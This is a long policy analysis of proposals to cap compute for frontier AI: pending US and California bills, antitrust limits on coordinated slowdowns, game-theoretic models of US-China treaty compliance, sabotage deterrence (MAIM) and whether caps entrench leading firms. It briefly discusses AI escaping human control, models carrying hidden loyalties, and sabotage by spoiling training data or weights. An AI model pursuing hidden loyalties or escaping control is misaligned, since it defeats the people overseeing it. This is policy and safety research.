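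Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, H.R. 9925, had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new one. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) said that the earlier version could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

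The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

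The SAFE draft is the only one of the three that could lead to a compute limit. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is an input, so this wording seems broad enough to allow a cap on training runs or on research compute. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft leaves the numbers to officials. They could tighten a limit as algorithms improved, which is hard when a statute sets the number, but they could also decline to set one.

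The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the draft would not take effect until 18 months after passage, or July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027. On their timeline, only the emergency orders could take effect before such AI arrives.

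Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September, John Kennedy prepared a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of these proposals was advancing.

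California may act first. SB 27, the bill that combines a research-compute cap with a waiting period, would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, counting both compute and pay, and that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues explain that the waiting period runs from the last change to a model's weights. During that period, a company may train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. Because any change restarts the waiting period, a company could not avoid it by improving its model in small steps, as it might under Amodei's version. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so the bill's start date of April 2027 would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

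**Chip tracking.** The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from passage to require that export-controlled advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they go abroad. Sellers would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The bill would help against smuggling, which Congress was investigating in December 2026. Members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of it. But the bill covers only exports, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where a cap would also require a register of chips.

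### The White House accord

President Trump has so far preferred promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

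The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its controls and audits concern how companies check their models, so a company could double its research compute and still keep every promise in the accord. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

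A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If those auditors had access to companies' computing logs, they could also check the compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it legally risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together, which would otherwise be the obvious solution when several want to slow down but each fears falling behind. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

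Good intentions are a weak defence in US antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association that had barred its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that jointly capped their research compute would probably make a similar argument. They could point out that their agreement did not restrict price competition, but it would still delay better products.

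A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. A chief executive takes more legal risk by promising to adopt a longer waiting period if competitors do the same. The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that publicly invited their rivals to restrict competition, even when no rival accepted.

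Newton suggests a waiver that would explicitly let AI companies work together on safety, and thinks it might be useful enough to outweigh fears that it would help the leaders consolidate their power. But a waiver for sharing safety research would not clearly cover a slowdown. For that, Congress would have to let companies:

- agree on a common limit, such as 15% of compute for research or a 60-day wait;
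- give an auditor figures that competitors normally keep secret, including their chip holdings and training schedules;
- agree on what happens to a company that breaks the limit.

The waiver would also have to block lawsuits by states and private parties, and it should not cover agreements on prices, customers or pay. Companies that operate in Europe would need similar protection from EU competition law.

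The Defense Production Act may offer a shortcut. It already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence and the Attorney General has approved. Officials would have to argue that slower AI development served national defence, which this administration seems unlikely to do.

Even with a waiver, any company could quit the agreement. A cap imposed by law would need no waiver, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with their rivals.

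### What Washington and Beijing have said

An American law would leave China free to continue, and American opponents of a slowdown often raise this objection. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. In a footnote, he welcomes a hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other. The White House announced the hotline during a Chinese state visit in September 2026 and also encouraged further cooperation.

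A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit anyone's compute. On the day the companies signed the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. Newton writes that the Trump administration actively opposes limits on how far models may advance, although it has at times run something close to a licensing system for new models. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position would rule out an agency like the one in Miotti's draft, but perhaps not a direct agreement with China.

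China has been more supportive of international institutions. In July 2025 its government published an action plan on global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The plan supports common safety standards, but it also urges countries to build more computing infrastructure, and Chinese officials regularly object to American export controls. A cap that froze the present ratio of American to Chinese chips would therefore give China little of what it has asked for. The American and Chinese governments have made one narrow agreement about AI and weapons. In November 2024 they affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

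### When a state would keep to a treaty

If the two governments signed a treaty, each would have to decide whether to comply or cheat in secret. Aarne and Petrie model this choice as a game between two equal players. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 1. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the treaty, and both race. The race may end in a catastrophe that ruins both, such as war or loss of control over AI. Otherwise, one side wins and the other gets nothing.

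Complying is the better choice for each side, provided the other complies, when:

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

W is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the treaty. The probability that the race ends in catastrophe is p, and q is the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The treaty holds if p is greater than 1 − 1/W, however good the cheater's chances are. For smaller risks, it holds only if q is below a threshold:

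| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Treaty holds if the cheater's chance of winning (q) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the second row reasonable. A state that valued territory and resources in direct proportion to their size might set W between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would set it near 1. They choose 1.5 as a compromise. For the risk, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double that figure because respondents allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate and probably left out lesser disasters such as a great-power war.

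**Detection.** Faster detection lowers q. If the other side discovered the violation at once, the race would be roughly even and q would be about 50%. Even then, a state that valued winning four times as much as the treaty (the last row of the table) would cheat however good the inspectors were, unless it put the risk of catastrophe above 50%.

A simple extension shows how good detection has to be. Suppose inspectors either catch a cheater early, which leaves an even race, or miss it until it has a 95% chance of winning. If W is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the treaty holds if inspectors catch at least 47% of cheaters early. If W is 2, they must catch at least 88% early.

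**Time to respond.** Catching a cheater early helps only if the other side then acts quickly. A government might spend months arguing about whether the evidence proved a violation while the cheater's lead grew. States could respond faster if they kept plenty of chips and staff ready to race, as they could under a treaty that relied only on inspection, but those chips would make the race more dangerous if the treaty collapsed. Chips that physically blocked forbidden work would remove this problem, but if one state found a way around the block, its rival would still be bound, and q could be very high.

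**Beliefs about the risk.** The model's result depends on what leaders believe p is, whatever its true value. Newton reports that the heads of AI companies think a catastrophe could come as soon as 2027, while the American government disagrees sharply with them about how near the danger is. If a government thought the risk was zero and put W at 2, even instant detection would only make it indifferent between complying and cheating. Evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections.

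The same inequality applies to the decision to sign, except that the leading state starts with better odds of winning. A leader that put its chance of winning at 80% and W at 1.5 would sign only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. The lagging state could offer concessions. If these raised the treaty's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2, the leader would sign at a 10% risk of catastrophe as long as its chance of winning was below 89%.

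Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is simple. They treat defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, though most governments would presumably rather lose to people than see everyone die. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of nothing, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to 70%. They also assume that any detected violation ends the treaty. Real states would face many doubtful cases, such as a refused inspection, and a treaty might survive a small violation if the offender temporarily accepted stricter checks.

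### Sanctions and chip embargoes

Racing is the only punishment in Aarne and Petrie's model, but states could add others. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as complying (W = 2), the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a cheater has a 65% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 1.17, compared with 1 for complying. If sanctions were certain and lowered the value of cheating by more than 0.17, the cheater would do better to comply.

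Under MIRI's draft agreement, the first responses would be measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. Members would also deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that did not join. The draft would permit cyber operations or military action only as a last resort, against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence.

Embargoes work slowly, because a state that loses access to new chips still has its old ones. If it had a large data centre, it could break MIRI's cap within hours, long before a shortage of new chips had any effect. An embargo works better against a state that would need years of construction to break the cap, as it might if the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP.

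The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it would have to relax those controls under a treaty before it could threaten to restore them. China would need a different threat against the United States, perhaps restrictions on the rare earths that many industries depend on. Sanctions might not deter a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage within a year.

### Threatened sabotage

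*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), co-written by a former chief executive of Google, rejects a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would forbid. It argues that states will break their treaties without the threat of force.

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they model on nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to dominate the world with AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of what it builds, so they have reason to disable the project first. They could respond in increasingly serious steps:

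1. Spies read the developer's messages and learn what to target.
2. Agents or hackers secretly spoil the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the model turns out badly.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage. A data centre above ground cannot currently be protected from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. Such a project could cost several hundred billion dollars and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want data centres far from cities and clear warnings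 about which acts would provoke which response.

In the example above, sabotage would need a 15% chance of stopping the cheater's project to make complying the better choice. This low threshold is the best argument for MAIM. The threat of sabotage would also let states demand inspections, since a government could open its data centres to show that they only served customers. Sabotage could therefore help enforce a compute cap as well as replace one.

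States may not agree on what justifies an attack. A large training run is a distinct event, but automated research goes on every day in data centres that also serve millions of customers. An attack would also only delay the developer, which would keep its knowledge and probably has copies of its weights elsewhere. The target might retaliate against the attacker's own data centres or escalate further.

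Some evidence also counts against the claim that MAIM is already in force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from letting AI improve itself without restraint. Yet Newton notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published accounts of their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Either rival governments do not yet see this work as a threat to their survival, or American companies do not expect anyone to stop it.

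### Destroying compute if the deal fails

The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a treaty that would let the United States and China each destroy the other's AI compute, but only by accepting the loss of its own. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If the treaty collapsed, neither side could use its chips in an AI race, which would remove the danger Aarne and Petrie see in treaties that rely only on inspection.

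The threat of destroying everyone's chips could also deter cheating. If destruction left each state with half of what the treaty gave it, W were 2 and the risk of catastrophe were 10%, complying would be the better choice as long as inspectors caught at least 59% of cheaters early, compared with 88% if the only punishment were a race. This assumes that the other side would carry out its threat. If it caught the cheater early, a race at even odds would be worth 0.9 to it, while destroying the chips would leave it with only 0.5. It would prefer destruction only if its chance of winning were below about 28%, so the threat is most believable against a cheater who is already far ahead.

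Critics object that the plan would create a new means of coercion. Each government would give its greatest rival the power to cripple a large part of its economy, and the rival could use that power in a dispute over trade or territory. American companies own far more AI compute than Chinese ones, so China might decide it would gain from destroying both countries' compute. An erratic leader might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI.

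Governments could also act on a false alarm, because they have no equivalent of missile-detecting radar for a runaway AI project and would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Critics add that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling such disagreements. The plan would make each side's research visible to the other and leave them to bargain over what to forbid.

Plan A responds that a more detailed structure was considered and rejected, though a better one would be welcome. It argues that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. It also argues that the plan would spread power more widely than the alternatives, because more companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public could see how developers trained it. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but it does not explain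 what would stop a government from using the threat for other purposes.

A milder penalty might reduce that danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip whose licence ran out could fall back to a basic set of rules instead of stopping. Those rules could allow most ordinary uses and block AI research, so a state that withdrew its approval would stop its rival's research without shutting down hospitals or banks that relied on AI. But if three blocs shared control and a majority had to approve, any two could still coerce the third. The fallback rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips, so a treaty signed in the next few years would probably have to do without them.

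## Whether caps would entrench the leading companies and states

Compute limits could protect the companies and states that are already ahead. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Trent noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed within hours after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. Trent called "frontier" "a word that sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Whether a limit would protect the leaders or help their rivals catch up depends on its design.

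### Models and chips that already exist

Because MIRI's agreement would leave existing models in use, the owner of Grok 4 could keep selling a model trained with about 500 times as much compute as a newcomer would be allowed. Better algorithms would close that gap in 5.7 years if efficiency tripled each year. But the agreement's restrictions on research, which make the cap last, would also prolong the old models' advantage. If they slowed efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take more than 15 years.

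Newcomers could download the best open-weight model, build products on it and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Their disadvantage would be roughly the gap between the best open and closed models when the agreement began. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by making the owners of exempt models sell access at a regulated price, or by ending the exemption after a few years. Miotti's 2023 draft would avoid the gap by banning the use of any model above the limit, but this would take away tools that many people already rely on.

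A limit on chips entrenches current owners if it applies only to new purchases. Google could keep its 5 million H100-equivalents, while a company with none could buy very few. A cap on each owner's share of total holdings weakens the largest owners' position, because they have to sell first.

Capping every company's research at 15% of its computing power would leave the present ratios between companies unchanged. OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so it could devote 261,000 to research. A smaller company with 100,000 could devote 15,000, leaving OpenAI with 17 times as much. A cap could also exempt companies that spend little, as SB 27 does for those spending less than $1 billion a year. If the smaller company were exempt and used 66% of its chips for research, OpenAI's advantage would fall to about fourfold.

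But a growing company would lose most of its research compute when it crossed the $1 billion line. An allowance would avoid this. If every company could use 50,000 H100-equivalents for research, plus 15% of the rest of its compute, OpenAI would get about 304,000 and the follower 57,500, a ratio of about five to one.

### The cost of compliance

Fixed costs burden small developers more than large ones. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $10 million to $20 million, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs $1 billion to $2 billion. If audits, security and paperwork came to $10 million per model, they would add 50% to 100% to the cost of the smaller run and at most 1% to the cost of the larger one.

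This problem mostly affects reporting thresholds and licensing schemes, which let developers train large models if they meet certain conditions. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme based on how American regulators certify new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to start training a model above a compute threshold. The developer and the regulator would agree on tests during training, and the developer could release the model only if it passed them. The paper lists keeping the regulatory burden low among its five main challenges. It also calls for strict information security at the regulator, partly to protect competition.

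*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models how an established developer keeps a rival out. The rival enters only if it could attract the companies that build products on foundation models and earn enough from them to cover its cost of entry. The established developer can prevent this by committing to a low price or by making its own technology less open, but only the second method lets it keep charging a monopoly price.

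Compliance costs, which that model leaves out, would add to the cost of entry. Suppose a rival expects an operating profit of $100 million. It would enter if entry cost $80 million, but not if a licence added another $30 million. With the licence requirement in place, the established developer would no longer need a low price to deter it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) replies that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run. No start-up, university or open-source group can pay for such a run, so in practice the rules would apply to the largest technology companies and their partners. This is a good answer as long as the threshold stays near the frontier, and Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time.

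If the threshold stays fixed, more and more developers will cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will grow from about 20 at the end of 2024 to 165 by the end of 2028, and the number above 10²⁶ FLOP from none to 81. Regulators could raise a reporting threshold to exempt smaller developers, or charge fees in proportion to compute.

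A ban has to tighten as algorithms improve, so each year it brings smaller developers under inspection. Governments would probably have to pay for those inspections if they wanted small developers to survive.

### Permits and the highest bidder

If a government enforces a cap on compute growth by selling permits for new chips, an established company can often outbid a newcomer even if the newcomer would use the chips equally well. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year without competition, and a rival's entry would leave each of them with $4 billion. The rival would pay at most $4 billion a year for the permits it needs, while the established company would pay up to $6 billion to keep the rival from getting them.

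Who holds the permits would matter more as AI became more important to the economy. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Software is easy to copy, so the scarce input would be physical capital such as chips and robots, and its owners' share of income would approach 100%. Whoever held the permits would then control access to much of the economy's income.

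Growiec and colleagues include state-issued compute permits in their survey of ways to spread that income. They conclude that lasting reductions in inequality are most likely if the public receives a share of the returns on capital. One version would give each person a stake in the capital stock. They warn that ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell these stakes.

Permits that companies need to trade cannot have that protection, so a government would have to prevent hoarding in other ways. It could limit how many permits one company may hold, reserve some for new companies and make all permits expire after a few years. It could also share the auction proceeds with the public.

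Reserved permits would do little to help newcomers that still had to rent their chips from the leading companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, similarly complained that the original version of an American plan to give academic researchers more compute would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies.

### Leading companies and the rules

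Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Karpf thinks this requirement would give the company an advantage. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay going public.

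Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence only because a government can impose severe penalties. He also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff do will eventually apply to work there, and that matching those salaries would require money from the people who fund Anthropic. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

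In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) similarly warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed. Karpf also wants stronger enforcement, including by the Federal Trade Commission. Both object to companies designing their own regulation. That objection does not apply to a limit that a legislature writes and a public agency enforces.

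Amodei mentions in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. He also promises there that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This gives his critics some support, because a slowdown that leaves everyone's position unchanged benefits whoever is ahead.

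In his November essay, Amodei admits "a real tension" between using a lead to improve rivals' safety practices and speeding up the field by being ahead. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also outlines legislation, which partly answers Karpf's complaint that monitoring does not work without the force of government behind it.

The wording of a law would matter more than Amodei's motives. If improving on the best model available anywhere triggered his waiting period, the leader would have to wait, but a follower that was only catching up would not. If improving on a company's own previous model triggered it, both would have to wait and the leader would keep its lead.

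Companies can lobby against any limit, and the AI Now Institute expects those that control scarce compute to use policy advocacy to strengthen their market position. A research-compute cap gives companies more opportunities to influence the rules than a cap on chips, because officials have to define which research makes AI more capable. A company could press for a definition that exempted its own projects. With a training-run cap, it could press for a limit just above the compute its next model needs.

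Public funding for evaluators would reduce these risks, and so would barring them from joining a company they had recently examined. Legislators can also take proposals from groups that do not sell AI, such as MIRI and the AI Futures Project, which both want stricter limits than Amodei does.

### Projects allowed above the cap

Some proposals would let one project exceed a training-run cap that applies to everyone else. *Taking control*, Miotti's companion paper to the 2023 treaty draft, proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium with this exemption, though the draft itself does not mention it.

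A critic of exempting an international consortium argued that the whole case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such AI safely, and that this applies to an international body as much as to OpenAI or the American military. The consortium should not train above the limit if doing so may not be safe, and if it is safe, countries will want to do it for their own important projects. The critic thought people could accept a limit with no exceptions, but not one that let a supposedly more responsible group build and control what was forbidden to them.

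This objection is very strong if the main danger is that AI escapes human control. It is weaker if the danger comes from haste, theft or misuse, because those depend on who is in charge. A single project would have no rival to race against, so it could stop for months after a worrying test, and it could keep its weights in fewer places. But it would hold a legal monopoly on the most capable AI, which would entrench it more completely than any compliance cost could.

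Belfield describes a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together and gradually absorb the remaining efforts. He argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less adversarial than projects run by large technology companies or single states. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan, so if a cap exempted this project, the American bloc would be above the limit and China below it, at least at first.

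Governments could reduce the danger by exempting particular training runs instead of an institution. Rival states would have to approve each run, and the inspectors who enforced the cap would monitor it. Members could also agree in advance to share access to the resulting models on equal terms. China and the United States would probably approve few runs, which is an advantage if the runs are dangerous but a serious loss if they would have produced new medicines.

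### When a uniform cap helps followers

Defenders of caps can reply that a limit with no exemptions restricts the leaders first. Suppose the leaders train with 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and a cap stops anyone from going above 10²⁷. If the follower's largest run grows fourfold each year, it closes the hundredfold gap in:

log(100) ÷ log(4) = 3.3 years

Without the cap, the leaders might keep increasing their runs fivefold a year, as leading developers have since 2020. After 3.3 years their runs would be about 200 times as large as the follower's, instead of the same size. In this example the cap helps the follower far more than the leaders.

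Even when companies' training runs are the same size, **secret algorithms** could preserve much of the leader's advantage. If the leader's software gets ten times as much out of each operation, the follower would need 10²⁸ FLOP to match the leader's run of 10²⁷. Before the cap, a rich follower could have made up for worse software with a larger run. Under the cap that would be illegal, so it has to discover, buy or copy the leader's methods. If the leader's efficiency also triples each year while the follower's only doubles, the software gap grows almost fourfold in the 3.3 years the follower takes to catch up in hardware.

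**Customers** help the leader by supplying data and paying for the next round of investment. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on their own users' feedback, which a follower cannot download. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP might cost a follower $4 billion to $20 billion in all, if its final run accounted for a tenth to a quarter of its research spending, as at the developers Denain and Wu studied.

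**Chips already owned** would still give leaders an advantage, because a cap on the computing power used in each training run does not limit the number of runs. A leader with a million H100s could try a dozen ideas at full scale for each one tried by a follower with 79,000, or use the spare chips for automated research.

A regulator could help followers by combining the training-run cap with a limit on research compute that restricts the largest developers most. It could also require leaders to license some of their algorithms. But spreading better algorithms would weaken the cap for everyone, so a regulator that put safety first would have good reason to keep those algorithms secret.

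### How far behind the followers are now

The lag between open-weight and closed models is one measure of how hard it is to catch up, since many open-weight developers have far less compute than the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. Several flagship models were between two and six months behind at release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

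Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, using its own capabilities index. Its data also suggest that followers reach a given score with much less computation than the leaders used:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146.5 |
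| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with about 1/86 of the training compute. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, though, and Kimi K2.5 used about 1/11 of the training compute of GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5, both closed models, speculative.

The real lags are probably longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the secret ones are a better guide. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Unreleased models matter most for self-improvement, because a developer can use them in its own research.

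If followers can get this close with so little compute, a training-run cap may not protect the leaders for long. But the same efficiency lets developers reach dangerous capabilities while staying below the cap. Evidence that followers can easily work around a cap therefore reduces the concern about entrenchment but increases the concern that the cap won't restrain anyone.

How the followers catch up also matters. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling American models. The Chinese commentary *Chinese Models Were Quiet for Two Months: Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?* (She, 2026) reports Moonshot's reply that the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 came mainly from original changes to the architecture. The commentary argues that K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the accusation, because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some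 evidence against the accusation, but Moonshot could have used material it already had.

If distillation explains much of the catching up, the strictest rules for counting compute would stop followers from catching up that way. Under Aguirre's accounting, a follower that trained on Claude's output would have to add the compute used to train Claude to its own total, and might exceed a cap that Claude had met. Leaving out the teacher model's compute would keep the market more open but make the cap easier to evade.

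Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. A cap that actually stopped the leaders from advancing would end that pattern, since the level the followers have to reach would stop rising.

### Freezing the American lead

The same test applies to states. If an agreement let both sides grow at the same percentage rate, the American hyperscalers would keep their 14-fold lead over all Chinese companies. If it froze the American stock and let China's double each year, China would catch up in 3.8 years.

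Chinese companies would need millions more chips to reach the ceiling, and American export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, restrict their access to them. According to She, these companies are already short of computing power and money, and between late July and late October they released only faster, cheaper models and no flagships. An equal ceiling for both countries would mean little to Beijing if only one of them could buy enough chips to reach it.

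A cap on training runs would treat the United States and China more equally than a freeze on chips would. Chinese companies own roughly a million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month if all the chips could work together. Under a cap at that level, China could therefore train models as large as any American one. The United States would still have far more chips for running experiments and automated researchers and for serving customers.

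The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an exemption for those already ahead can last for decades. It recognised five nuclear powers in 1968 and committed them to negotiate on disarmament, and all five still have nuclear weapons. Belfield uses the treaty as a model for an agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. Any state could qualify, so the rule is formally fairer than a list of permitted powers. But the countries that make the chips would have great influence over who got them.

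A fairer agreement would set the same ceiling for every country, stop the United States from adding computing power, and relax export controls as China accepted inspections. Smaller countries would also need a share, or at least guaranteed access to the models, since a freeze would leave most of them with almost no chips. The American government would give up a large advantage, so it would probably agree only if it thought an unrestricted race was very dangerous.

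### Concentration of power without limits

The market for AI may not stay open and competitive without caps, which weakens the objection that caps would entrench the leaders. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI to become more unequal than ownership of other capital. High training costs limit the lead to a handful of companies, and the best software can spread almost instantly to all the available hardware, so the company that has it takes most of the market. If AI did all the research, even a short head start could grow into a very large lead, as it does in Chan and colleagues' model.

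Such a lead could also give a few people political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that seizing a country has so far required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI could replace them. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

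A lead cap or share cap makes exclusive access to the best models less likely, because several companies would have the chips to build comparable ones. A training-run cap does less, since a company could still keep its best model to itself. Compute limits can't be used to detect a hidden loyalty in a model. To find one, outsiders would have to examine the model and how the company trained it.

Whether entrenchment is acceptable depends largely on how fast the leaders would pull away without a cap. If Chan and colleagues' model is roughly right, a cap that froze followers' current lag of several months would leave power far less concentrated than an unrestricted race would. If progress does not accelerate that way, followers will probably keep catching up without a cap, and imposing one would protect the leaders for little benefit.

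Raschka's figures do not yet show the leading companies increasing their lead. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026. But if AI now improves twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the same number of days represents about twice the difference in capability. The leading companies could also be starting to build a much larger lead with models they have not released.

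Governments could abuse a monopoly too, and Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company executives. A state that enforced a cap would decide which companies could train large models, and its inspectors would know what every developer was doing. If the law exempted military data centres or a national project, officials could build the most capable AI while preventing everyone else from competing. A cap would guard against this only if it also bound the government, and if courts, legislators and other states could check that the government complied.
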